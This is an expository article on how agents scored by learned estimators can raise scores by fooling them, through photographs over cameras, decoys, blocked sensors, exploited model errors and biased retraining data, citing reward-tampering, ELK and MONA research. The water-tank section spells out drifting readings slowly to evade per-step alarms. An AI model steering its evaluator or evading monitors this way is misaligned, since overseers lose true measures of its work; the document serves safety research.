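# How an agent scored by a learned estimator can change the estimator's beliefs by acting on the world

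## What does it mean to score an agent by a learned estimator?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot arm, a game-playing program, or the controller of a building's locks and alarms. Designers shape its behaviour through a score, a number that training or planning pushes the agent to make as large as possible. In chess, a few lines of code can compute the score because the program holds the whole board in memory. A robot that packs parts into boxes is harder to score because whether a part is in the box is a fact about the world, and the computer receives only a camera image and perhaps some force readings.

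One common answer is to train a second model to estimate from the readings whether the part is in the box, and to use that estimate as the score. The robot can then score well by putting the part in the box, or by doing something else that makes the second model wrongly estimate that the part is there, such as holding a photograph of a full box in front of the camera.

In robotics, learned visual reward models increasingly replace rewards that engineers design by hand. These models score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined one called Robometer, which takes eight frames from a robot's attempt and returns a probability of success. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but when the failure consisted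 of opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

### State, readings and belief

The usual vocabulary comes from the theory of planning under uncertainty, as presented in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A *state* describes everything in the world that matters for the task, such as where the part is, where the gripper is, and whether the box is open. The *target* is the state, or set of states, that the designers want. An *action* is what the agent does at one moment. An action's outcome usually depends partly on chance, so a transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

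No part of this set-up observes the state directly. Each action is followed by a *sensor reading* o, and a second function, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability of that reading when action a has led to state s′. The *estimator* turns the history of readings and actions into a *belief* b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state. A belief distinguishes near certainty from an even split between possibilities, which a single best guess would not. A properly computed belief contains everything in the past readings and actions that bears on the present state, so the estimator can discard the history.

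After each action, the estimator revises its belief in two steps. It first predicts how likely the action was to lead to each state, given the states the world might have been in before.

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction with the new reading, raising the probability of states in which that reading was likely and lowering the rest.

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\;\bar b(s')}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

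The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal cell when it is there, but the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that moves into a wall stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells and moves east. The prediction step puts probability one third on the goal. The sensor reading then shows an ordinary cell, which rules out the goal, and the correction step leaves beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 in the four cells. After another move east and another ordinary reading, the belief in the easternmost cell is 0.736. No reading has distinguished that cell from the first two. The robot became more confident by combining readings that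 look uninformative with a model of how its actions move it.

The *score* is the belief that the target holds, which means adding up the probabilities of all the states in which it does:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{target}} b(s)$$

Planning researchers use the term ρPOMDP for problems in which the reward depends on the belief. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) traces the term to work by Araya and colleagues in 2010. Such rewards often measure how much uncertainty the agent has removed, which suits a robot sent out to explore. Scoring an agent by belief in the target is another problem of this kind.

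It seems odd to score an agent by what it believes. Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that the agent in their own formalism seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that this causes no problem because they build the estimator from a correct model of the transitions (T) and the readings (O). The scoring is safe only under that condition. If T and O are correct, a belief of 0.9 means that the target holds in nine out of ten situations with that history, and an agent that maximises its expected score also maximises its real chance of success.

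A learned estimator is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because engineers do not specify T and O and the model has to learn them from recorded data. The model's version of T is called its *learned dynamics*. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, defines such a model's internal state as a learned summary of the history and does not assume that it equals the physical state. Whether the summary is good enough depends on what it is used for, since two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that matters for choosing safely. According to the survey, evaluating other systems is one of the main uses of these models, and the value of such an evaluation depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates and whether it covers the conditions in which that system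 will operate.

Many current scorers do not visibly carry out the two steps. A network such as Robometer maps frames to a probability, whatever it computes internally. The update formula then gives the probability the network should output, and we can still ask how far its actual output departs from that.

### A camera and a photograph

A camera watches a box that may contain a part. If the part is in the box, the camera's software reports "part in box" with probability 0.95. If the box is empty, it gives the same report with probability 0.05. The estimator starts with a belief of 0.5 that the part is in the box. It has learned that a part stays where it is between readings, so its prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction step can change it.

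One positive report gives

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95.$$

The rest is easier to follow in odds. A positive report is 19 times as likely from a full box as from an empty one, so each positive report multiplies the odds that the box is full by 19. Two of them take the odds from 1:1 to 361:1, a belief of 0.997.

If the box is empty but a photograph of a full box is in front of the lens, the camera still reports "part in box" twice, and the estimator again computes a score of 0.997. No one has touched the estimator, and its arithmetic is correct. The error is in the figure 0.05, which it learned from empty boxes in plain view. With the photograph in place, the camera gives the same report whether the box is full or empty, so the reports carry no information about the part. An estimator that took the photograph into account would have stayed at 0.5. The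 second report increases the error because the estimator treats the two false reports as independent, when one photograph caused both.

The robot can even score higher with the photograph than by putting the part in the box. If it puts the part in the box, its score averages about 0.95 over two readings, because the camera sometimes misses the part. A photograph good enough to produce a positive report every time always gives 0.997.

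### Three ways to raise the score falsely

An agent can obtain a high score without achieving the target by changing the estimator, corrupting its training data, or altering the sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes similar distinctions for reward functions in general, which are programs that turn information about the world into a reward.

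*Direct tampering* changes the estimator's code, parameters or output. In a partly real example from Everitt and colleagues, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code. A capable player could use it to set the score directly. This counts as direct tampering because the moves, though ordinary game actions, change the program.

Corrupting the training data changes what the estimator will learn without altering its program. An agent might do this by editing the data files or by acting physically. For example, suppose engineers retrain the estimator on the packing robot's own runs, and the robot always rattles the box just before it places a part. The retrained estimator may treat rattling as a sign of a full box, and the robot could then score well by rattling the box without filling it.

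*Steering the estimator* means raising the score by acting on the world in ways that change the estimator's belief without achieving the target. The estimator runs as designed, on readings its sensors really delivered. The photograph is a simple example. Another, from Everitt and colleagues, is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Writing on fooled sensors and deluded agents is mostly about steering. Corrupted training data belong to the same problem when the agent corrupts them by acting on the world, as the rattling robot does, because the agent's actions in front of the sensors again make the belief wrong.

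Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the inputs of a reward function when it pushes the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task outside its intended range. If someone puts a photograph in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the link between the image and the part is broken. That link stays intact when a robot opens the wrong drawer, because the camera accurately shows the wrong drawer open and the reward model misjudges the image. Everitt and colleagues would class this as gaming a badly specified reward, not input tampering. Both count as steering, because in both the agent's actions produce a false belief that raises its score. The difference still matters in practice because a better judge of images would catch the wrong drawer but could not detect a perfect photograph from the image alone.

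Steering also doesn't require intent. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn only from a video-language model's scores, compares perceived success with true success. High perceived success with low true success is reward hacking, while low values of both mean that the robot never found a useful signal. An agent that stumbled on a high-scoring trick during training and kept it is therefore reward hacking, just like one that planned the trick.

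### From the delusion box to the diamond in the vault

The idea began with idealised agents. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control the channel through which its reward arrives, and would then no longer do what its users meant the reward to teach. In 2011 Ring and Orseau made this precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed a device, the *delusion box*, between the world and the agent's senses and let the agent program it. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ), where d is any function the agent chooses. They considered four kinds of agent. Those built to collect reward, to reach a goal defined on observations, or to predict their inputs would all use the box, while the fourth, built to gain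 knowledge, would not do so consistently. Ring and Orseau's arguments assume unlimited computing power, but their premise is modest, since an agent in the real world has a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors.

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed scoring by belief as a remedy for agents that tamper with their own observations. He would compute the reward from the agent's model of the world and use observations to keep that model accurate. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond over its lens does not believe that the picture is a diamond. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the proposal depends on an accurate model, and gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. The essay regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading,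 in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. For a learned estimator, though, the two problems overlap, because an agent steers the estimator's beliefs by exploiting inaccuracies in its model.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, asked how to give an agent *environmental goals*, which are goals about the world rather than about its own sense data. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns from examples to recognise a successfully built bridge, then plays a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Its trainers can add examples of television sets to the training data, but they cannot list every such trick in advance.

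The best-known example is the vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. It searches through sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera. The report calls both of these *sensor tampering*, and its main concern is whether people could extract the predicting model's information about such cases.

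No single name for this problem has become standard. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering and the delusion box problem as the same thing. *Measurement tampering* usually refers to cases where several separate measurements of an outcome all come to indicate success although the outcome did not occur.

### The apricot on the plate

The Arbital article *Environmental goals* illustrates the difficulty with an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a button on seeing an apricot there, and the button sends the agent its reward. As long as the person presses the button only when an apricot is on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put apricots on plates. The two differ if the agent can fool the observer with easily made fakes, get hold of the button, alter the connection between the button and its own input,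 or take over that input. In the terms above, the fakes are steering, and taking over the input is direct tampering.

The article then describes a toy problem that someone could build. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept S, which stands in for the camera, and a simple reward R. In the first phase of training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every number in its output to between 0 and 0.5. Under this restriction, only the first m variables change, and R equals E₁ as long as the others stay at zero. The designers later lift the restriction. Some non-zero settings of the other variables then produce reward with no apricot on the plate, and the agent can bring them about more easily than it can get an apricot onto the plate.

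Let E₂ equal 1 when a picture of an apricot covers the lens, and let the reward be 1 if either E₁ or E₂ is 1. While the clipping lasts, E₂ is always 0, so every record fits the rules "reward means an apricot" and "reward means an apricot or a picture" equally well, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Suppose that placing a real apricot succeeds six times in ten and putting up the picture always succeeds. Once the clipping ends, an agent that maximises R will put up the picture. The rule that produces the reward has not changed, but the agent has reached a situation in which that rule gives reward for something the designers did not want.

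Replacing the button with a learned estimator does not remove the problem. If the estimator learned in the first phase what an apricot looks like, it learned from scenes without pictures on the lens, and its confidence in what it sees plays the same role as the camera's 0.05.

Arbital presents it as an untested proposal and sets two conditions on a solution. First, the agent should use its wider range of actions to get better at putting apricots on plates, which rules out simply freezing what it learned in the first phase. Second, the toy world must not contain any sensor whose connection to the apricot the agent can never break. Otherwise, an agent that had only learned to maximise that sensor's reading would pass the test, but would fail once it could put a television screen in front of the sensor.

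## By what routes can actions in the world change what the estimator believes?

An agent can make the estimator's belief wrong by corrupting the prediction step or the correction step, or by preventing a reading that would have corrected a bad prediction. If the estimator keeps learning, the agent can also influence what it learns.

### Changing what a sensor reading means

The photograph of a full box causes an error in the correction step, because the agent has changed what produces the readings and the estimator still interprets them the way it learned to.

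Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The reward function counts the diamonds observed in a goal area, but the observation covers only four squares near the agent. Whenever the agent steps on one special square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal area. The fakes add no reward until the goal area is in the agent's view, so the trick combines false readings about diamonds with a true reading about location.

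This can also happen with much simpler sensors. Suppose a heating controller's score depends on an estimate of a room's temperature, and the only thermometer is on one wall. The controller can switch on a lamp beside the thermometer. The thermometer still measures the air around it correctly, but the lamp has warmed that air, so the reading no longer indicates how warm the room is.

### Building a decoy

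An agent can also leave the sensors alone and make something that has the features the estimator measures but lacks the property the designers want. If the estimator recognises a full box by a silver patch, the robot can lay kitchen foil in the box. The camera accurately shows a silver patch, but the estimator wrongly infers that the box contains a part. That inference worked on the training data because nobody had a reason to put foil in the boxes.

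According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is amplifying features that correlate with high scores but don't cause success. The survey attributes this to compression, in which an evaluator reduces what it examines to a summary and gives the same score to everything with the same summary. For example, an evaluator that checks only final answers gives the same score to a careful deduction and a lucky guess with invented working. The agent can then produce whichever version is easiest.

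A decoy therefore only has to be convincing in the features that the estimator measures. Foil would not fool a person who looked into the box. Adding a scale under the box makes the decoy harder to build, since the robot now needs foil and something heavy, but it does not rule decoys out. Sometimes the agent barely needs a decoy. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model reported success before the nut was in place, and the predicted reward rose during training although the robot never completed the task.

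### Going where the learned dynamics are wrong

The prediction step can mislead the estimator even when every reading is accurate. Suppose that the target in the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues is now the easternmost cell. The estimator starts with the same belief as before and still expects nine moves in ten to succeed, but the robot is in the westernmost cell on a patch of oil, where its wheels spin without moving it. Each reading correctly shows an ordinary cell. After two attempted moves, the estimator's belief that the robot is in the easternmost cell is 0.736, as it was for a robot on a dry floor. After five, it is 0.97.

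Learned dynamics tend to have such patches because of how engineers collect the data. To model a machine, engineers traditionally drive it through its whole range first. But a system that learns while doing a task gathers most of its data on the way to the goal, and its model is accurate mainly there. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained models on this kind of data for a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The models' predictions for states sampled from the whole range quickly got worse.

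A model can be accurate on average and still contain a damaging error. Lambert and colleagues started with a model that a controller used to earn a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller do badly. The reward fell to 98, while the model's fit to its validation data improved slightly.

An agent that searches for a high score will tend to find these errors. Suppose a robot chooses among 1,000 manoeuvres. The estimator correctly gives 999 of them a 0.8 probability of success, but it gives the last one 0.99 when the true probability is 0.1. The estimator's average error is less than 0.001, but a robot that picks the manoeuvre with the highest predicted success will pick the bad one every time. Wang and colleagues describe the same tendency in planning, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too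 optimistically.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how general the problem is. Its definition compares two transition models, such as the real one and a learned one. The pair is exploitable if some policy π does better than another policy π′ under the first model and worse under the second:

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

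Here a policy is a rule for choosing actions, J is the total reward a policy can expect, T is the real transition function and T̂ is the learned one. The paper proves that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that change over time, every pair of models is exploitable unless one of them scores every policy the same or the two rank all policies identically. Exploitation is also essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies that do not change over time. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety in general, though under a relaxed definition the agent is safe within some planning horizon.

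These results concern a planner that tries out policies inside its own model. An estimator that receives no sensor readings is in nearly the same position, because it forms its belief only by running the learned dynamics forward. Readings limit the error by correcting the belief along the way. The theorem also guarantees only that the model misranks some pair of policies. The loss from choosing the worse policy could be tiny, and a search might never find that policy.

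### Keeping the revealing reading away

An agent can sometimes raise its score by keeping evidence of failure from the estimator. Suppose a robot gets a part into the box seven times in ten and drops it on the floor the other three. A camera shows the floor. The estimator's belief that the part is in the box is 1 if the floor is clear and 0 if the part is lying there. The score averages 0.7, the true success rate.

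Now the robot blocks the camera on every attempt. An estimator that accounts for the blocked camera has only the usual success rate to go on, so it gives each attempt a 0.7 chance of success, and the robot gains nothing. If the estimator instead treats not seeing anything fall as a sign that nothing fell, it gives each attempt a chance of 1.

The robot can do better against the first estimator by blocking the camera only after it drops a part. It then scores 1 on the seven successes and 0.7 on the three failures, an average of 0.91. This works as long as the estimator treats the blockage as an accident. Once the estimator learns when the robot blocks the camera, it treats a blocked view as proof of failure, and the average returns to 0.7.

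In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for a person watching an AI assistant. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing the true state. Under interference, a person who knows the assistant's policy is less certain but can still form calibrated beliefs, so things they believe with probability 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time. False confidence arises when the person misunderstands the policy, for example by taking each thermometer reading at face value when the assistant influences the readings.

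Emmons and colleagues also prove that even an assistant that shares the person's goals must sometimes interfere. For instance, choosing what to show may be its only way to pass on something it knows.

Training on human judgements can reward concealment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of behaviour determine the reward, when those people see only part of what happened. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another, if people overestimate its performance by more on average and also give it a higher score. It shows *overjustification* if people underestimate its performance by less on average but it performs worse, as a packing robot might if it stopped to hold every part up to the camera. If one policy gets the highest score but does not perform best, and another performs best but does not get the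 highest score, the first must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

When sensor readings stop, the estimator updates its belief using only its learned dynamics. A robot could put a part in the box in full view of the camera, block the camera, and then take the part out. If the estimator has learned that parts stay where they are, it will keep assigning a high probability to the part being in the box for as long as the camera is blocked.

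### Sudden jumps and gradual drifts

The same dynamics can also expose false readings. An estimator that predicts each reading can compare its prediction with the one it receives, and a large gap suggests that something is wrong. This makes it harder to fake a sudden change, but it helps much less against a slow one.

Suppose an estimator tracks the water level in a tank, in centimetres. Its learned dynamics predict that the level stays the same from one step to the next. At each step it moves its estimate by 0.2 of the gap between the reading and the prediction:

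$$\hat x_{t+1} = \hat x_t + 0.2\,(y_{t+1} - \hat x_t)$$

The agent controls the float that the level sensor reads, and it wants the estimator to believe that the water has risen by 10 cm. The sensor's reading is y, the estimate is x̂, and an alarm sounds if the gap between them reaches 1.

If the agent raises the float by 10 cm at once, the gap between the float and the estimate is 10 cm and the alarm sounds immediately. So the agent raises the float by only 0.5 cm at first. The estimate rises by 0.1 cm, and the agent raises the float by another 0.1 cm, which restores the gap to 0.5 cm. After 100 such steps, the estimate is 100 × 0.1 = 10 cm too high, and the alarm has never sounded. The agent has to keep raising the float, because if the float stayed 0.5 cm too high, the estimate would stop rising once it reached the same level.

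The alarm's weakness is that it checks each gap separately. Suppose honest gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single gap of 0.5 is only 1.25 standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable. But these gaps are all on one side of zero, while honest gaps fall on both. If honest gaps are independent, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.4/√100 = 0.04. A mean of 0.5 is therefore 12.5 standard errors from zero, which honest readings would practically never produce.

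Engineers have long used cumulative tests of this kind. Factories use the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, mainly to detect a gradual shift or trend (Maghsoodloo, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, 2013). According to SAS's documentation, *XCHART Statement*, it is more efficient than a chart that judges each point separately for shifts between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) applies CUSUM to the gap between reading and prediction to detect attacks on the sensors of physical machinery.

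At each step, the test adds the gap to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm when the total reaches 2, the false gap of 0.5 raises the total by 0.25 per step, so the alarm sounds at the eighth step. The estimate is then 0.8 cm too high instead of 10 cm.

Whether a test detects a steady false gap depends on how it combines the gaps. The test in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) measures each gap in standard deviations, adds its square to a running total, and subtracts a fixed allowance at each step. With a single sensor, the allowance has to be greater than 1. A steady false gap of 0.3 is 0.75 standard deviations, and its square is about 0.56, so the total never grows, while the estimate would drift by 6 cm in 100 steps. The evidence was that the gaps shared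 a sign, which squaring removes. The plain mean of the gaps over those 100 steps would be 7.5 standard errors from zero.

A patient agent can still shift the estimate without failing a test on the mean. To stay within two standard errors over 100 steps, it must keep the average gap to 0.08, which moves the estimate by 1.6 cm. Over 10,000 steps, the permitted gap shrinks to 0.008, but the agent has 100 times as many steps in which to act, so the error grows tenfold, to 16 cm.

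The figure of 12.5 also depends on the gaps being independent. Slow changes in light or temperature make neighbouring gaps similar. If the correlation between one gap and the next is 0.9, the same run of 100 is only about three standard errors from zero. No test of gaps can detect a fake whose readings match those of real success.

### Shaping what the estimator learns

An estimator that keeps learning can learn from enough false readings that the level in this tank rises by 0.1 cm a step. It then predicts the rise, so the gaps between its predictions and the readings shrink towards zero, and the cumulative test has nothing left to add up.

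An agent can mislead the estimator without producing any false readings, by controlling which situations are recorded. Suppose an estimator has data on a robot dropping ten parts towards a box, seven of which landed in it, and its learned dynamics put the chance of success at 0.7. The robot then makes its next 90 drops very carefully in view of the camera, and all of them land in the box. The estimator now has 97 successes in 100 and raises the figure to 0.97. Later the robot works behind a shelf, where the camera can't see it, and throws parts carelessly, so that half of them miss. The estimator has only its learned dynamics to go on, so it still gives each throw a 0.97 chance of success.

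Research on *performative prediction* deals with this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model θ produces its own data distribution, D(θ). Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining, which changes the data again. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

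Perdomo and colleagues compare stable and optimal models using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one value of the input, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the real probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a model fitted without accounting for its own influence predicts 0.70, which pushes the real probability to 0.75. After retraining, it predicts 0.75, and the real probability becomes 0.7625. Repeated retraining converges to about 0.767, where the prediction equals the real probability.

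This accurate model has an average squared error of about 0.179, which is not the smallest possible. A model that predicts 0.90 pushes the real probability to 0.80 and has an average squared error of 0.170. Its prediction is wrong, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports the related finding that a prediction can make itself perfectly accurate and still score arbitrarily badly. A predictor that only minimizes error can thus gain by making the world more predictable, even if its predictions become less accurate.

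*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions. A stable policy is the best one in the environment it brings about, but another policy may earn more in the environment that it would bring about itself. The paper gives an example with two actions, where playing the first with probability θ changes the reward of the first to ½ − εθ and of the second to ½ + εθ. Always playing the second is stable and earns ½ per step. With ε = 0.2, playing the first a quarter of the time earns 0.525 per step, because it raises the reward of the second.

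When an estimator retrains on an agent's runs, the agent's policy determines the data, the data determine the estimator, and the estimator computes the reward. This loop is stable when retraining returns the same estimator and no other policy scores better against it. Whether the boxes contain any parts is a separate question that depends largely on where the labels come from. If people look into the boxes before each retraining, a robot that has learned to rattle empty ones will stop being rewarded for it and may look for another trick. If the labels are the estimator's own confident judgements, retraining reinforces its mistaken belief that the boxes contain parts, and the loop can be stable with every box empty.

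Retraining may also fail to reach full stability. Earlier proofs that it succeeds assume that a small change in policy causes only a small change in the environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the learner choose at random from a mixture of policies. Learning can then always reach *local* stability, in which no slight adjustment looks like an improvement. But *global* stability, in which no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces, can be impossible. Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount.

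In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can push a learning process in the direction it prefers. In their example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an already settled fact, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.

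An agent can sometimes manipulate an estimator's beliefs even when it cannot change them on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. Normally the agent earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can take an action that makes it earn the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the average does not change. But the agent will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Checking that an estimator's average belief stays the same would miss this manipulation, because it changes the cases in which the belief is high.

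A similar concern applies to the agent that Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The agent tries to increase people's long-term power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It calculates this power from its world model, which includes a model of how people behave. Under their measure, someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. A person who can attain four goals therefore has 2 bits, but a model that overrates the person's abilities and counts sixteen goals gives 4 bits, even though the person has not become more capable.

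Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in how the world model is trained, how detailed it is and which goals it includes could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. They connect this to performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning, since the agent's actions affect its future reward and the observations its models are based on. They do not report a case of this, but propose that independent critics test for it. Their agent maximises its objective softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best, partly because errors in the model will make some actions seem empowering when they are not.

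### Why the agent need not intend any of this

An agent can use any of these routes without knowing that the estimator exists, because training or search keeps whatever raises the score. A robot that tries a thousand random movements and repeats the one with the highest score will keep a movement that happens to block the camera at the right moment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares model exploitation with mimicry in biology. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp benefits from a bird's imperfect model of what stings. The resemblance evolved without any planning by the flies, because birds ate more of the ones that looked less like wasps.

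Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners that could make their own task easier. Each learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for each minimized the expected error at that step. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed all the randomness from the first at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, so it reduces the total error over the two steps if the variance of the first number is greater than that.

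Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a learner's parameters to reduce its present error, did not teach learners the trick, because the benefit comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This could produce high rates of the unwanted behaviour. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 faced an easier problem, so they had lower errors when the learners were compared and were copied. Both set-ups used the same measure of error, and no learner represented the trick except in the two numbers it predicted.

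## When does an agent have reason to fool the estimator?

An agent has reason to steer the estimator when faking success earns a higher expected score, after costs, than doing the task:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{fake}] - c_{\text{fake}} \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{task}] - c_{\text{task}}$$

Each cost c covers whatever the designers charge the agent for, such as time or energy.

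### How greater ability can reverse the comparison

In the packing robot example, a full box scores 0.95 on average after two camera reports, an empty box in plain view scores about 0.05, and a well-placed photograph scores 0.997. Early in training, the robot gets the part into the box 40% of the time and the photograph into position 10% of the time. Trying to pack then scores 0.41 on average and trying to place the photograph scores 0.15, so the robot packs. Later it succeeds at either 95% of the time. Packing then scores 0.90 on average and the photograph 0.95, so the robot has reason to use the photograph.

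The robot has become much better at its job, and anyone who tested it early would have found nothing wrong. The comparison reversed because faking was harder to learn but could eventually earn a higher score. If fetching the photograph takes 0.1 more effort than fetching a part, the robot keeps packing, at least until it finds an easier way to fetch the photograph. An agent with limited effort may also split it between doing the task and looking good.

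Greater ability can also give an agent reason to do the task instead of fooling the estimator. If the camera never missed a real part and the robot never dropped one, packing would score 0.997, as the photograph does, and even a slight extra penalty for using the photograph would make packing the better choice.

Ring and Orseau derived a similar threshold for an agent that isn't sure whether its world contains a delusion box it can program. Suppose it gives this probability P. Programming the box to output the maximum reward of 1 is then worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects a reward of r̄ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

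$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.2 honestly will use the box once it is 56% sure that there is one. An agent that earns 0.95 may wait until it is 95% sure. Impatience lowers this threshold. For Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If it can fake the required observations in 3 steps and really reaching the goal takes 10, it will use the box when the probability that there is one is above 1/128.

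Planning further ahead can also make an honest agent deceptive. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera that watches the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, which ends the episode when the camera sees it. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera's view, the episode continues and the agent can get both boxes into the hole. An episode in the public version lasts at most 50 steps, according to Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), so getting both boxes in earns at least 1.5, while the honest route earns less than 1.

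The agent gains nothing immediately by blocking the camera, so it has reason to do so only if it looks far enough ahead to take the second box into account. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and gave it a signal of how useful each step was for the intended task. When they made this signal noisy, agents with a short horizon failed at the task, agents with a longer horizon pushed in a single box as intended, and agents with a still longer horizon blocked the camera. Heath reports that, in the released results for a neural network, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. An agent that optimised one step at a time, with a reliable signal, never blocked it.

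### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Comparing expected scores takes numbers that designers rarely have. A *causal influence diagram* helps answer the coarser question of whether the agent's action can affect its score through a given variable at all. Everitt and colleagues draw decisions as squares, the quantities that the agent maximises as diamonds, and all other variables as circles. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

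An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

To apply this to sensors, Everitt and colleagues add a variable that simpler models leave fixed. They write the reading at time t as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

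where S is the state and Θ is the *sensor relation*, meaning the way the reading depends on the features of the state that matter for the task. A clean lens gives one value of Θ, and a lens with a photograph over it gives another. Input tampering pushes Θ outside its intended range, which allows for ordinary changes such as a robot turning its head.

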